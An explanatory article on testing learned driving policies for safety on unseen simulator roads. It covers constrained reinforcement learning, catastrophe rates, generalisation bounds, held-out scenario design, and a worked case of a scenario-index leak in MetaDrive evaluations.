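# Testing safe driving policies on unseen environments: catastrophe rates, bootstrap intervals and transfer tests

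## Driving policies, safety cost and the example used throughout

A driving policy is a rule that an automated car uses to choose its steering and acceleration from what it observes. Engineers can write the rule by hand or have a computer learn it in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. Researchers often call a learned policy safe because it rarely crashes in that simulator. To test that claim, they have to run the policy on roads it was not trained on, define what counts as a catastrophe, count the catastrophes, and estimate how much that count could vary by chance.

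### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step the policy receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward. One drive from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Over many thousands of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to a high return more likely.

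In driving, the reward function usually rewards progress and penalizes crashes. The documentation of highway-env, a collection of simple driving environments, describes its typical reward as a speed term plus a collision term. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator with a slightly more detailed reward. The car is rewarded for the distance it advances along its lane, with a little more for speed. At the end, it receives +10 if it reaches its destination or −5 if it crashes or leaves the road.

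Someone has to choose the sizes of the penalties and rewards, which determine how a driving policy weighs collisions against reaching its goal. In the simulator that Emerge Lab documents, the default penalty for hitting another road user is 0.5 and the default reward for reaching the goal is 1.0, so two collisions cancel out one arrival. These defaults make training work, but few people would defend them as a judgment about road safety. Different values would produce a policy that drives differently.

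### A budget for unsafe driving

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two things. Alongside the reward, the simulator returns a second number, the cost, which is above zero only on unsafe steps. In the tests of safe learning that Li and colleagues built, each time step in collision with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building adds a cost of 1. The designer no longer prices a crash in units of progress. Instead the designer sets a budget $d$, the average cost per episode that the policy may run up, and asks for the best driving available within it:

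$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is its expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected episode cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed this form as the standard way to state the problem of learning safely. One advantage of this form is that people can discuss a budget such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per drive, on average" without knowing anything about the reward.

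PPO-Lagrangian is a common method for solving the constrained problem. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a general-purpose training algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The Lagrangian part is a penalty weight, $\lambda$, which starts near zero. The policy trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch of driving the algorithm adjusts the weight. In its simplest form the adjustment is

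$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost of the episodes in the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the latest episodes cost 45 on average. The weight goes up by 0.2, and every unsafe step now takes 0.2 more out of the policy's score. If the average later drops to 15, the weight comes down by 0.1. The exchange rate between crashing and progress is still there, but the algorithm now searches for the one that brings average cost to the budget.

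Cost responds to the weight with a delay, so the weight tends to rise too far and then fall too far. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes PPO-Lagrangian as simple and popular but prone to large oscillations, because good starting values and learning rates are hard to choose. Training can therefore end with the average cost above the budget.

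### Why meeting the budget is not enough

Even a policy that meets the budget may be unacceptable on a road, because the constraint applies to an average. For example, suppose three invented policies each drive 100 episodes under a budget of 25.

| Policy | Episode costs | Average cost | Meets the budget? | Episodes with cost above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 at 0, 5 at 400 | 20 | yes | 5 |
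| B | 100 at 20 | 20 | yes | 0 |
| C | 100 at 30 | 30 | no | 0 |

Policy A passes because its 95 clean drives keep the average within budget, even though the other five each have a safety cost sixteen times the budget. Policy C fails, although its worst drive is far milder than A's five bad ones. The training algorithm cannot distinguish A from B, since only the average enters the update of $\lambda$. After a batch like A's, it would lower the penalty on unsafe steps.

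Under the default values in *Environments*, a page of the MetaDrive simulator's documentation, one step lasts a tenth of a second. An episode cost of 25 therefore corresponds to 2.5 seconds of unsafe driving, and a cost of 400 to 40 seconds.

A budget $d$ on average cost only loosely limits how often an episode can far exceed it. Cost is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of episodes with a cost of at least $4d$ is at most the average cost divided by $4d$. A policy whose average cost is exactly $d$ can therefore reach four times the budget or more in up to 25% of episodes.

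For this reason evaluators count bad episodes as well as averaging cost. A violation is an episode whose cost exceeds $d$. A catastrophe is an episode that exceeds a stated severity threshold, which in the example below is a cost of $4d$. The catastrophe rate is the share of episodes that are catastrophes. It is meaningful only if the report states which roads and traffic the episodes came from, since the same policy will have different rates on empty straight roads and busy roundabouts.

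### Simulators, scenarios and the two kinds of seed

A driving simulator models a road, a car and the surrounding traffic in small time steps. An episode begins with a reset, in which the program builds the scene and returns the first observation. At each step, the policy supplies steering and acceleration, a physics engine computes the car's motion, the other vehicles move by their own rules, and the program returns the next observation with its reward and cost. The episode ends when the car arrives, the step limit is reached, or another ending condition set by the designer is met. In MetaDrive's safety environments, the episode continues after a collision and the cost keeps accumulating, so a single drive can reach a cost of 400.

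The basic MetaDrive observation is a list of numbers rather than an image. Li and colleagues give the policy 240 distance readings, like those from a laser scanner with a 50-metre range, along with the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the road edges, and the relative positions of checkpoints along the route. They sacrificed photographic realism for speed, and the simulator can run at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC.

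A scenario is a road layout with its traffic and the car's starting position. Older driving simulators mostly came with a fixed set of hand-made maps, so a policy could encounter every map. MetaDrive uses procedural generation, in which an algorithm assembles new maps from road blocks (straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts and junctions). The algorithm picks a block type and its details (length, curvature, number of lanes) at random, rotates the block to connect it to an open end of the existing road, and checks that it does not overlap the earlier blocks. If it does, the algorithm tries another block, and after too many failures it removes the previous block and continues from there. It stops when the map has the required number of blocks.

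The supply of roads is effectively endless, and each scenario has a number, called the scenario index. The same index under the same settings produces the same road layout, so evaluators can test two policies on the same road and other laboratories can repeat the test.

The usual name for this number, "seed", is ambiguous. In MetaDrive's code, the argument that selects a scenario is called `seed`, although the log messages use "Scenario Index". Machine-learning researchers also use "seed" for the number that starts the random-number generator when training begins. This training seed determines such things as the initial state of the neural network and the random actions it tries. Two training runs with identical code and different training seeds yield two different policies, and one may drive much better than the other.

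Both uses of "seed" appear in the same papers, sometimes a few lines apart. "Five seeds" may mean five separately trained policies, while "seeds 10000 to 10019" means twenty roads. Comparing results across training seeds shows how much they depend on chance in training, and comparing them across scenario indices shows how much they depend on which roads were drawn. Testing two trained policies on a great many roads therefore gives a lot of information about those two policies but rather little about the method that produced them.

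### The running example

Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming, of Iowa State University, wrote two papers in 2026 about the same training method. In the first, *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), they criticized PPO-Lagrangian because cost appears only once a collision has begun, so the penalty weight adjusts only after harm is done. They proposed adding a signal that might show danger coming.

The signal comes from CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP is frozen, so its weights do not change during training. It compares rendered images of the scene with a few descriptions of good driving, such as "the car is following the road and lane markings correctly", and a few of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". When an image matches the good descriptions well, the policy receives a small reward bonus of at most 0.1 per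 scored step. A confidence factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the bonus when neither group is clearly the better match. The policy never receives the images, and CLIP is not used after training.

Tetteh and Fleming also included the average match with the bad descriptions in the update of $\lambda$, and in June they presented this term as the part that anticipates collisions. In their second paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), they found that the term never exceeded 0.005 in the logs of 189 training runs, while the gap between average cost and budget was typically about 15. In practice, then, the variant differs from the baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, only by a reward bonus.

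Both methods trained for a million steps per run with a budget of 25, which sets the catastrophe threshold at 100. The driving tests use three MetaDrive settings.

| Setting | Road blocks per map | Traffic density |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 7 | 0.35 |

Traffic density is a simulator parameter that does not convert simply into a number of cars. In a demonstration on ten default maps in MetaDrive's documentation, the average was 8 vehicles per map at a density of 0.1 and about 43 at 0.5. Map size and traffic both increase from Easy to Hard, so either could cause a difference between two settings.

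The June paper's claim about unseen roads was based on its results in the Medium setting. Tetteh and Fleming trained five policies with each method, using five training seeds. Each policy then drove 20 scenarios, with indices 10000 to 10019, for a total of 100 episodes per method. They described these scenarios as held out, meaning excluded from training and from every choice made during development. Catastrophes occurred in 41% of episodes with the baseline and 26% with the vision-language variant, while violations fell from 51% to 35%. Tetteh and Fleming reported a 95% interval of 5 to 26 percentage points for the fall in catastrophes, which they called their strongest evidence that the method generalises. They claimed no such gain for the other two settings, where the catastrophe rate rose from 30% to 35% on Easy and fell from 33% to 31% on Hard.

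Both methods had episodes costing more than 100 over a quarter of the time, so by Markov's inequality neither kept to the budget of 25 on these roads. If 41 episodes in 100 each cost more than 100, the average over all 100 must be above 41, whatever happened in the other 59. By the same arithmetic, the variant's average was above 26. So even as first published, the finding showed only which of two over-budget methods had fewer disasters, and it gave no ground for calling either one safe.

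Tetteh and Fleming's September 2026 paper no longer supports the comparison that showed a fall from 41% to 26% on Medium.

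## Why low crash rates in training may not carry over to new roads

Tetteh and Fleming were right to look for the fall from 41% to 26% on unseen roads, whatever the result. A low crash rate in training shows only that the policy can drive the training scenarios with few crashes, and very different rules can achieve that. One rule is to watch the road and keep clear of its edges and other cars, while another is to steer left after twelve seconds because that is where the bend is. Both earn the same reward and the same cost on the training map, so training does not favour the first.

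### How a policy ends up safe only on its training roads

In the crudest failure, the policy memorizes the training maps. When a MetaDrive policy trains on only a handful of maps, its distance readings and checkpoint positions distinguish nearly every spot from the others, so the network can learn a separate action for each one. On a new map, the readings match none of the learned spots, and the network interpolates between the actions it learned, which may not suit the new road.

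A policy can also react to the wrong part of the scene. Suppose that on every training map the sharp bends come just after a ramp. A policy that slows down at ramps will take all those bends safely, but it will enter a sharp bend at full speed the first time there is no ramp before it. Such coincidences are common when there are few training maps. Suppose a scene can have 1,000 irrelevant features, each with a 50% chance of being present at any given bend. In a training set with five bends, about 31 of these features ($1000/2^5$) will be present at all five by chance. With fifty bends, the expected number is practically zero. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives lower bounds on an agent's performance in training and in new environments, and concludes that making the agent less sensitive to irrelevant features helps it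 in new environments.

Some dangers are also rare or absent in training. If a danger occurs in a share $q$ of scenarios, a training set of $N$ scenarios misses it with probability $(1-q)^N$. For a danger found in 1% of scenarios, a training set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Even if the set includes one such scenario, the policy encounters it in about one training drive in a hundred, so crashing there barely changes the average performance that training improves.

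*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes a subtler difficulty. An agent trained in only a few conditions faces a kind of hidden information in a new one. It may see the whole scene and still not know how the environment works, because its experience fits several possibilities. A sensible driver who is unsure slows down and looks. On maps the policy has already learned, it has nothing to find out, so slowing down only loses reward and training removes the behavior.

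### Gridworlds and CoinRun

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this problem in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their first environments were 5-by-5 grids, each containing an agent, one goal and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earned +1 and touching the lava earned −1. If the agent did neither, the episode ended after 50 steps. They counted touching the lava as a catastrophe and a timeout as an acceptable failure. All the grids had the same rules, and the training and test grids came from the same distribution, so changed conditions cannot explain a failure on a test grid.

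Kenton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on up to 1,000 grids until its performance settled. A DQN estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into the lava on unseen ones, and the plain DQN did so even after training on 1,000 grids. The researchers cite earlier work on similar grids, where agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000.

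Two remedies markedly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. One was to train nine DQNs separately and average their estimates. The other was a "blocker", a classifier that learns from the catastrophes recorded in training and vetoes any action it predicts will be fatal. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents that used the blocker solved fewer new grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker vetoed too many harmless moves.

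The same methods did much worse in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels in which a character runs towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They then let the five agents vote on each action, or averaged their preferences. Neither ensemble did significantly better than a single agent, apart from a slight gain at 10 levels, and dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, did worse than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because mistakes take longer to become fatal in CoinRun. In the grids the lava is one step from the mistake, whereas in CoinRun the character jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to turn back. Driving looks more like CoinRun in this respect, since a car that enters a bend too fast leaves the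 road a second or two afterwards.

Disagreement between the five agents' estimates of future reward still gave some warning of catastrophes. On 1,000 test levels, it helped predict whether a catastrophe would happen at the next step, at least for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less in predicting catastrophes ten steps ahead, when a human would have had time to take over.

### More maps, fewer crashes

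The group behind MetaDrive first measured the effect for driving in PGDrive, an earlier simulator that builds its maps in the same way. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues trained policies on seven sets of between 1 and 1,000 scenes and tested them all on the same unseen scenes. They used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less driving because it reuses stored experience, and repeated every experiment five times.

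Policies trained on a single map did well on that map but badly on the test set. As the number of training maps grew, crashes and departures from the road became steadily rarer on unseen maps, and with the larger training sets, test performance matched training performance. Performance on the training maps got worse, because a thousand maps are harder to master than one. The policies with the best training scores were therefore the ones that generalized least. Li and colleagues found the same pattern again in MetaDrive.

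Li and colleagues also tested constrained methods on roads with scattered obstacles, counting crashes as cost. PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost budget of 3, had about half the test cost of a version that subtracted crashes from the reward. But with few training scenes, both methods had a low cost in training and a high cost on new roads, which Li and colleagues call overfitting of safety performance. This is expected from the update rule for the penalty weight $\lambda$. Once the policy has memorized the training maps, its average cost on them drops and $\lambda$ drops too, even if the policy would still crash often on new roads.

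MetaDrive's safety benchmark set a cost limit of 1. Li and colleagues say the Lagrangian version of SAC met this limit in training, but its average cost in testing was 1.90. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost in testing was 1.82.

Besides the number of training maps, the variety of traffic and the way road blocks are combined also affect how well a policy transfers. In PGDrive, Li and colleagues compared policies trained at a fixed traffic density of 0.1 with policies trained at densities varying from 0 to 0.4. The policies trained on varied traffic did better at every density tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither group had seen in training. They also trained one agent on 300 maps of a single road block each and another on 100 maps of three blocks. Both agents mastered their training maps. On new three-block maps, the agent trained on single blocks did worse, although it had trained on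 three times as many maps and had practised each type of block on its own. It had presumably learned to drive a roundabout and a ramp separately, but not how to handle the transition between them.

### A perfect score in one town

A more recent example uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with detailed hand-built towns. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) trained every policy in Town01, then tested it there and in one unseen town, Town02. Its agent first trains for 500,000 steps without any driving reward. During this phase, it earns reward for reaching situations where eight small predictors disagree about what will happen next, which encourages it to explore unfamiliar situations. It then trains for 10,000 steps with an ordinary reward for the task.

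They compared this curiosity signal with two others, ICM and RND, and with DreamerV3, an agent of the same architecture that trained on the task reward for all 510,000 steps. The table gives the share of lane-following drives that succeeded.

| Method | Town01 (training town) | Town02 (unseen town) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| InDRiVE | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| RND | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| ICM | 81.7% | 79.6% |

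DreamerV3 never failed in the town where it trained but failed in 11% of drives in the other. Ranking the top three by their Town01 scores would have reversed their Town02 order. In the collision-avoidance task, the drops were smaller for DreamerV3 (92.1% to 88.4%) and InDRiVE (96.4% to 94.8%), but larger for RND (93.6% to 88.8%) and ICM (93.0% to 85.0%).

These figures cannot serve as crash rates, because a drive also failed if the car touched a lane marking, left the road, went the wrong way or ran out of time. The simulated car also had no brake and could slow down only by coasting. Khanzada and Kwon ran 3,000 drives per method and task in each town (five training runs, four routes, three traffic levels, 50 episodes each), but all the drives on unseen roads took place in Town02, which may be unusually hard or easy.

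### What a sample of roads can guarantee

Probability theory makes that worry precise. Treat each environment $e$ as an independent draw from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $c(\pi, e)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ has a catastrophe when it drives there once. The quantity of interest is the average over roads the policy might meet:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[c(\pi, e)\right]$$

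Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, developed training algorithms that come with a guarantee about new environments. The algorithm has access to some set of environments, and the guarantee covers others from the same distribution that may not be in the set. It is a probabilistic guarantee, and they offer it for several definitions of safety. If safety means a catastrophe rate of at most $r$, a guarantee of this kind has the form

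$$\Pr\left(R(\pi) \le r\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where the probability concerns which environments happened to be available. The number $\delta$ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, one so mild that it lets an unsafe policy through.

We can see how many environments this takes by imagining a test that, after training, drives once in each of $n$ fresh environments. If the true catastrophe rate is $R$, the probability of no catastrophes in all $n$ drives is $(1-R)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $R$ gives about $3/n$, the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no catastrophes.

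| Fresh environments, no catastrophes | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Driving the same roads again does little to improve this. With $m$ drives in each of $n$ environments, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between environments and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between drives in the same one. Raising $m$ shrinks only the second term. For the question of how a policy does in a new town, the 3,000 drives in Town02 have $n = 1$.

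The training environments cannot stand in for fresh ones, because training has already fitted the policy to them. A policy that has memorized every training road has a training crash rate of zero however many roads there are, and it may crash on all the others. A guarantee from training results alone therefore has to hold for every policy that training might have produced. For a choice among $K$ policies and $N$ training environments with one drive each, a standard bound holds with probability $1-\delta$: the true rate of the chosen policy exceeds its training rate by at most

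$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

A small network with 50,000 weights of 32 bits each can encode up to $2^{1{,}600{,}000}$ policies, so $\ln K$ is about 1.1 million. The bound would need more than 550,000 training environments to drop below 100% and become informative. This is a worst case, and real training usually does far better, but only a test on other environments can show how much better.

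Kostas and colleagues assume a single shared distribution, which is hard to satisfy in driving. A guarantee for generated maps at a traffic density of 0.1 does not extend to rush hour. The calculations above also assume that scenes are independent, which is often not the case. A thousand scenes cut from one trip through one suburb provide far less information than a thousand independent scenes. $R$ is also an average, so if roundabouts make up 1% of the roads, a policy that crashes at every roundabout and nowhere else still meets a ceiling of 1%.

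### Whether endless maps make held-out tests unnecessary

The gap between crash rates on training roads and new roads may come from training on too few maps. A map generator can easily produce more, and in PGDrive, training on enough of them closed the gap. If every training episode uses a new scenario, the crash log from the last part of training already records driving on unseen roads.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this view in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They took recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and had one policy drive every controlled car in each scene, so that it trained against copies of itself. Each car had to reach the place where the human driver had ended up nine seconds later, without colliding or touching the road edge. After training the policy on 10,000 scenes, they tested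 it on 10,000 others. On average, 0.44% of the cars in a test scene collided and 0.31% went off the road, compared with 0.38% and 0.26% in training scenes. The total gap was about a tenth of a percentage point, although the worst-case bound for a network of this size, about 50,000 weights, would have allowed a gap of any size.

With enough training scenarios, the gap between performance on those scenarios and on new ones from the same distribution can almost disappear, but the number needed could not have been known in advance. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes, tested each on held-out scenes, and found that the gap became insignificant at 10,000. In PGDrive, 1,000 scenes or fewer were enough, while a DQN on a 5 by 5 grid needed more than 1,000. The crash log from endless training is a fair rough guide, but it combines crashes from many successive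 versions of the policy, all taking random exploratory actions, and developers have usually used it to tune their settings.

The headline figure of under 0.8% is a share of cars, but at least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of the 10,000 test scenes, or about 9% (elsewhere the paper gives 862). Many cars also started next to their goals and had almost nothing to do. Without those cars, the rates were 0.5% for collisions and 0.6% for leaving the road. One collision per 200 nine-second drives is one every 30 minutes, a figure Cornelisse and colleagues also give. They cite one crash per 24,800 km for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which is over 600 hours of driving at 40 km/h.

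The scenes contained no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The other moving cars ran the same policy, so the tests on new roads did not include unfamiliar drivers. The policy also performed poorly on rare manoeuvres. Only about 0.7% of the cars in the training data made a U-turn and 1.1% reversed, mostly out of parking spaces. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed the goals behind the cars in 13 test scenes, the share of cars that reached them fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from 0% to 10%. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes brought success back to 100%, but this doesn't show how the policy would handle a U-turn in scenes it hadn't trained on.

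More variety in generated maps does not prepare a policy for conditions the generator never produces. In a small transfer test, Li and colleagues ran their PPO policies from the MetaDrive map experiment on 100 real Waymo scenes. Policies trained on more generated maps did no better than those trained on few. The researchers then kept the training set at 100 scenes and varied the share of real ones from none to all. A larger share of real scenes raised success on the real test scenes but lowered success in training, because the real scenes were harder. Selecting a policy by training success alone would therefore have favored the one trained without any real scenes, which did worst on the real test scenes.

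## Choosing held-out scenarios and checking that they are unseen

A low catastrophe rate on test roads means little unless the evaluator can show that the policy did not see those roads in training. Tetteh and Fleming could not show this for their June test, although they had noticed the problem and tried to fix it. Most of the work of preventing this failure happens before training starts, because nobody can reconstruct a missing training log afterwards.

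### State the population

The evaluator first writes down which driving situations the claim covers, because "safe on unseen roads" is too vague to test. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues build each scenario from four separate components, which supply the map, the traffic, the obstacles and the car under test. The description has to cover all four. For the Medium setting it might read "five-block maps from MetaDrive's generator, every index equally likely, traffic density 0.2, the default car", followed by the obstacle setting. The obstacle setting is easy to forget, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the number of objects on the road from 12 to 27 in a demonstration in MetaDrive's documentation, which used a map of five curves.

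Because every index is equally likely, roundabouts appear as often as the generator produces them, which may be far more or less often than drivers meet them in a real city. A claim about a particular city would need scenario weights from that city.

### Choose how far the test departs from training

The mildest test keeps the training settings and uses new scenario indices. Its results are in-distribution, and any claim about unseen roads needs at least this test. Tetteh and Fleming labelled their June results "out-of-distribution", but they trained and tested their Medium policies at the same Medium settings, so the test would have been in-distribution even with new roads.

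A new index is more likely to give a new sequence of blocks when the map has more blocks. Suppose the generator chooses among seven block types with equal probability. Three blocks allow only 343 sequences, so 10,000 training scenarios would contain each one about 29 times. A new index on Easy would change the curve radius or road length, but would hardly ever give a new sequence. With five blocks there are 16,807 sequences, and a new scenario has about a 45% chance of repeating one from training. With seven blocks there are over 800,000, so nearly every new index gives a new sequence. An evaluator who wants to test new sequences on small maps can hold some out of training, since MetaDrive also accepts an explicit sequence such as "XOS" for a junction, a roundabout and a straight.

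A harder test changes the generator's settings, such as traffic density, the number of blocks, lane width or tyre grip. MetaDrive's developers suggest training with wheel friction between 1.0 and 1.4 and testing between 0.6 and 1.0. They had found that friction above 1.2 makes little difference to performance, so the test range is harder. Changing one setting at a time helps. For example, between Medium and Hard, one test could add only the longer maps and another only the denser traffic.

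Tests with new settings should also use new indices. In one example from the same documentation, the developers generated maps of three and five blocks from the same indices, and each smaller map was either part of the larger one or similar to it in structure. A policy trained on Easy with index 7 could therefore start a Hard test with index 7 on a road it had trained on.

Held-out scenarios differ most from the training scenarios in a transfer test, which uses maps from another source, such as recorded traffic, or a different simulator or traffic model.

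### Reserve two sets and fix the list

Developers repeatedly use test results to compare step sizes for the penalty weight, choose which saved version of a policy to keep, and drop ideas that seem to fail. Once a scenario has informed a choice like this, it is no longer held out, even if no policy ever trained on it. So the evaluator reserves a development set for these everyday decisions and a final test set that no one uses until the policies are finished.

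Using the same test set to choose a policy and report its catastrophe rate tends to make the rate look too low. Suppose ten policies each have a true catastrophe rate of 30%, and each drives 100 independent episodes. Their measured rates will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 23% on average. A developer who picks that policy and reports 23% understates its true rate by seven percentage points. On a fresh test set, the same policy would score about 30% on average.

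In June, Tetteh and Fleming used indices 10000 to 10019 for both. Their first run gave a catastrophe rate of about 40% for both methods. They decided that the setup was at fault, changed it and tested on the same indices again. They also used these indices to compare three wordings of the CLIP descriptions on Easy and Hard and, after looking at the failed runs, to try a higher starting penalty weight on Hard. This is ordinary development work, and they reported it openly, but it made the twenty scenarios a development set. The same indices were used again in September, as the first 20 of 50.

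Recorded scenes need more care because neighbouring clips often come from the same trip, so the test set may contain the next ten seconds of a training scene. The evaluator should therefore reserve whole trips or districts for testing.

The evaluator next fixes the test list, before seeing any final policy. Each entry gives the scenario index, the generator settings, the traffic, the starting position and the simulator version. The indices are either a random sample from the reserved range or the whole range. Every policy drives every listed scenario. If the simulator fails to build a scenario, the evaluator records the failure and keeps the entry on the list, because replacing difficult scenarios would change the population.

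### Separate the ranges and log the training

In MetaDrive, two settings define the pool of scenarios. The parameter `start_seed`, despite its name, is the first scenario index, and `num_scenarios` is the size of the pool. In an example from MetaDrive's documentation, the training simulator starts at 1000 with 1,000 scenarios and the test simulator starts at 0 with 200. Training then uses indices 1000 to 1999 and testing uses 0 to 199. In general, a training range of $N$ scenarios starting at $a$ and a test range of $M$ scenarios starting at $b$ have no index in common when

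$$a + N \le b \quad \text{or} \quad b + M \le a$$

Leaving a gap between the ranges is wise because, for recorded scenes, the same documentation gives the range as start to start plus number, inclusive, which contains one more index than the pool size.

MetaDrive can run only one simulator per process, so its developers recommend using separate processes for training and testing, or closing the training simulator before opening the test one. Reusing the training simulator for evaluation would test the policy only on training scenarios, because that simulator accepts only training indices.

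A log of the scenarios used in training shows whether training stayed within the range set aside for it. MetaDrive includes the current scenario index in its end-of-episode information, so the training program only has to write one number per episode to a file. The evaluator then checks whether any number in the file is also on the test list.

Different indices can build the same road, so test roads can repeat training roads even when the two sets share no indices. The example simulator in MetaDrive's *Build New Env* tutorial has only three maps and selects one by dividing the index by 3 and taking the remainder, so indices 0, 3 and 6 all give the same map. If a policy were trained on indices 0 to 999 and tested on 1000 to 1019, the indices would not overlap, but every test map would have appeared in training.

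The evaluator can detect repeated scenarios by comparing short codes, called hashes, computed from their contents. After a reset, the program lists the road blocks with their lengths, curvatures and lane numbers, and computes a hash from the list, so identical lists give identical hashes. It computes a second hash from the starting vehicles and obstacles. The program stores both hashes for every training episode and every test entry, and the evaluator compares them. Twenty test entries should normally yield twenty different map hashes, none of them in the training log. This comparison finds only exact repeats, because changing one curve by a centimetre changes the hash. To find near-copies, the evaluator can compare the sequences of block types and look at the closest matches.

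### How indices 10000 to 10019 became 0 to 19

In their June appendix, Tetteh and Fleming described what they called a seed-leak bug. The number they asked for was not the number of the scenario they got. With $N$ scenarios in the pool, the actual scenario was

$$\text{scenario} = \text{requested index} \bmod N$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. They had requested indices 10000 to 10019 from a pool of 100. Since 10000 is exactly 100 times 100, the remainder is 0, and the twenty requests landed on scenarios 0 to 19, inside the training set. Their cure was to enlarge the pool to 10,000, which they said made the test scenarios genuinely unseen. But 10000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0.

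| Requested index | Scenario with a pool of 100 | Scenario with a pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10001 | 1 | 1 |
| 10019 | 19 | 19 |

The fix did not change any of the test roads. In September, Tetteh and Fleming acknowledged that with a pool of 10,000 scenarios, index $10000+i$ selects scenario $i$, and they reclassified all their MetaDrive results as in-distribution.

No other pool size would have worked either, because a remainder after division by $N$ always lies between 0 and $N-1$, the same range as the pool. With 20,000 scenarios, index 10000 would keep its number, but training could also draw scenario 10000. Training and testing need different ranges for the test roads to be unseen. MetaDrive can supply such held-out scenarios, for example from a test simulator that starts at 20,000. In September Tetteh and Fleming said that held-out scenarios were not available,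 which is true of their evaluation procedure but not of MetaDrive itself.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming found a catastrophe rate of about 40% for both methods and took the lack of a difference as a sign that the test roads overlapped with training. But a policy that has practised on the test roads should usually crash less on them, so overlap would be a strange explanation for a rate of 40%. After the change, the rates were 41% and 26%. This was the difference they had expected, and they stopped investigating. Since the test roads were the same before and after, the new difference must have come from something else, such as different training, different traffic or chance.

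Their two papers also disagree about which pool produced which result.

| Pool size | June account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 40% for both methods | 41% for the baseline, 26% for the variant |
| 10,000 | 41% for the baseline, 26% for the variant | no reduction, under a revised protocol |

In June, Tetteh and Fleming stated that all the MetaDrive results in the main paper used 10,000 scenarios. In September, they plotted the same 41% and 26% as an "earlier evaluation" with a pool of 100, and they did not explain the change. At least one of these accounts must be wrong. A saved configuration file for each result would have shown which pool size was used. In both accounts, the test roads were scenarios 0 to 19 of the training pool, so the results don't support a claim about unseen roads.

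### In the pool or actually seen

A scenario in the training pool is one that training could have drawn, but not necessarily one that a policy drove. The two accounts differ greatly on whether a policy drove the scenarios in its pool.

Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so each of Tetteh and Fleming's policies drove at least 1,000 episodes in its million training steps. Assume that every episode drew its scenario uniformly from a pool of $N$. The probability that $E$ episodes include a given scenario at least once is

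$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^E$$

For 1,000 episodes and 10,000 scenarios, this is about 9.5%. Shorter episodes raise this percentage because more of them fit into a million steps. The figures below are calculated under this assumption and are not measurements from the papers.

| Average episode length (steps) | Training episodes | Chance of having driven a given scenario, pool of 10,000 | Expected number seen among 20 test scenarios |
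|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 18.1% | 3.6 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 33.0% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63.2% | 12.6 |

With a pool of 100 roads, a policy would drive each road about ten times in even 1,000 episodes, and the chance of missing a given road would be less than one in 20,000. So if the September account is right, the policies behind the 41% and 26% figures had almost certainly driven every test road repeatedly. If the June account is right and the episodes were long, most of the test roads were new to each policy.

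Nobody can now identify those roads, because Tetteh and Fleming did not log the scenarios drawn in training. With a log, they could have counted, for each policy, only the test episodes on roads it had not driven. This would have kept part of the evaluation usable, although the repeated use of the scenarios in development would still have been a problem.

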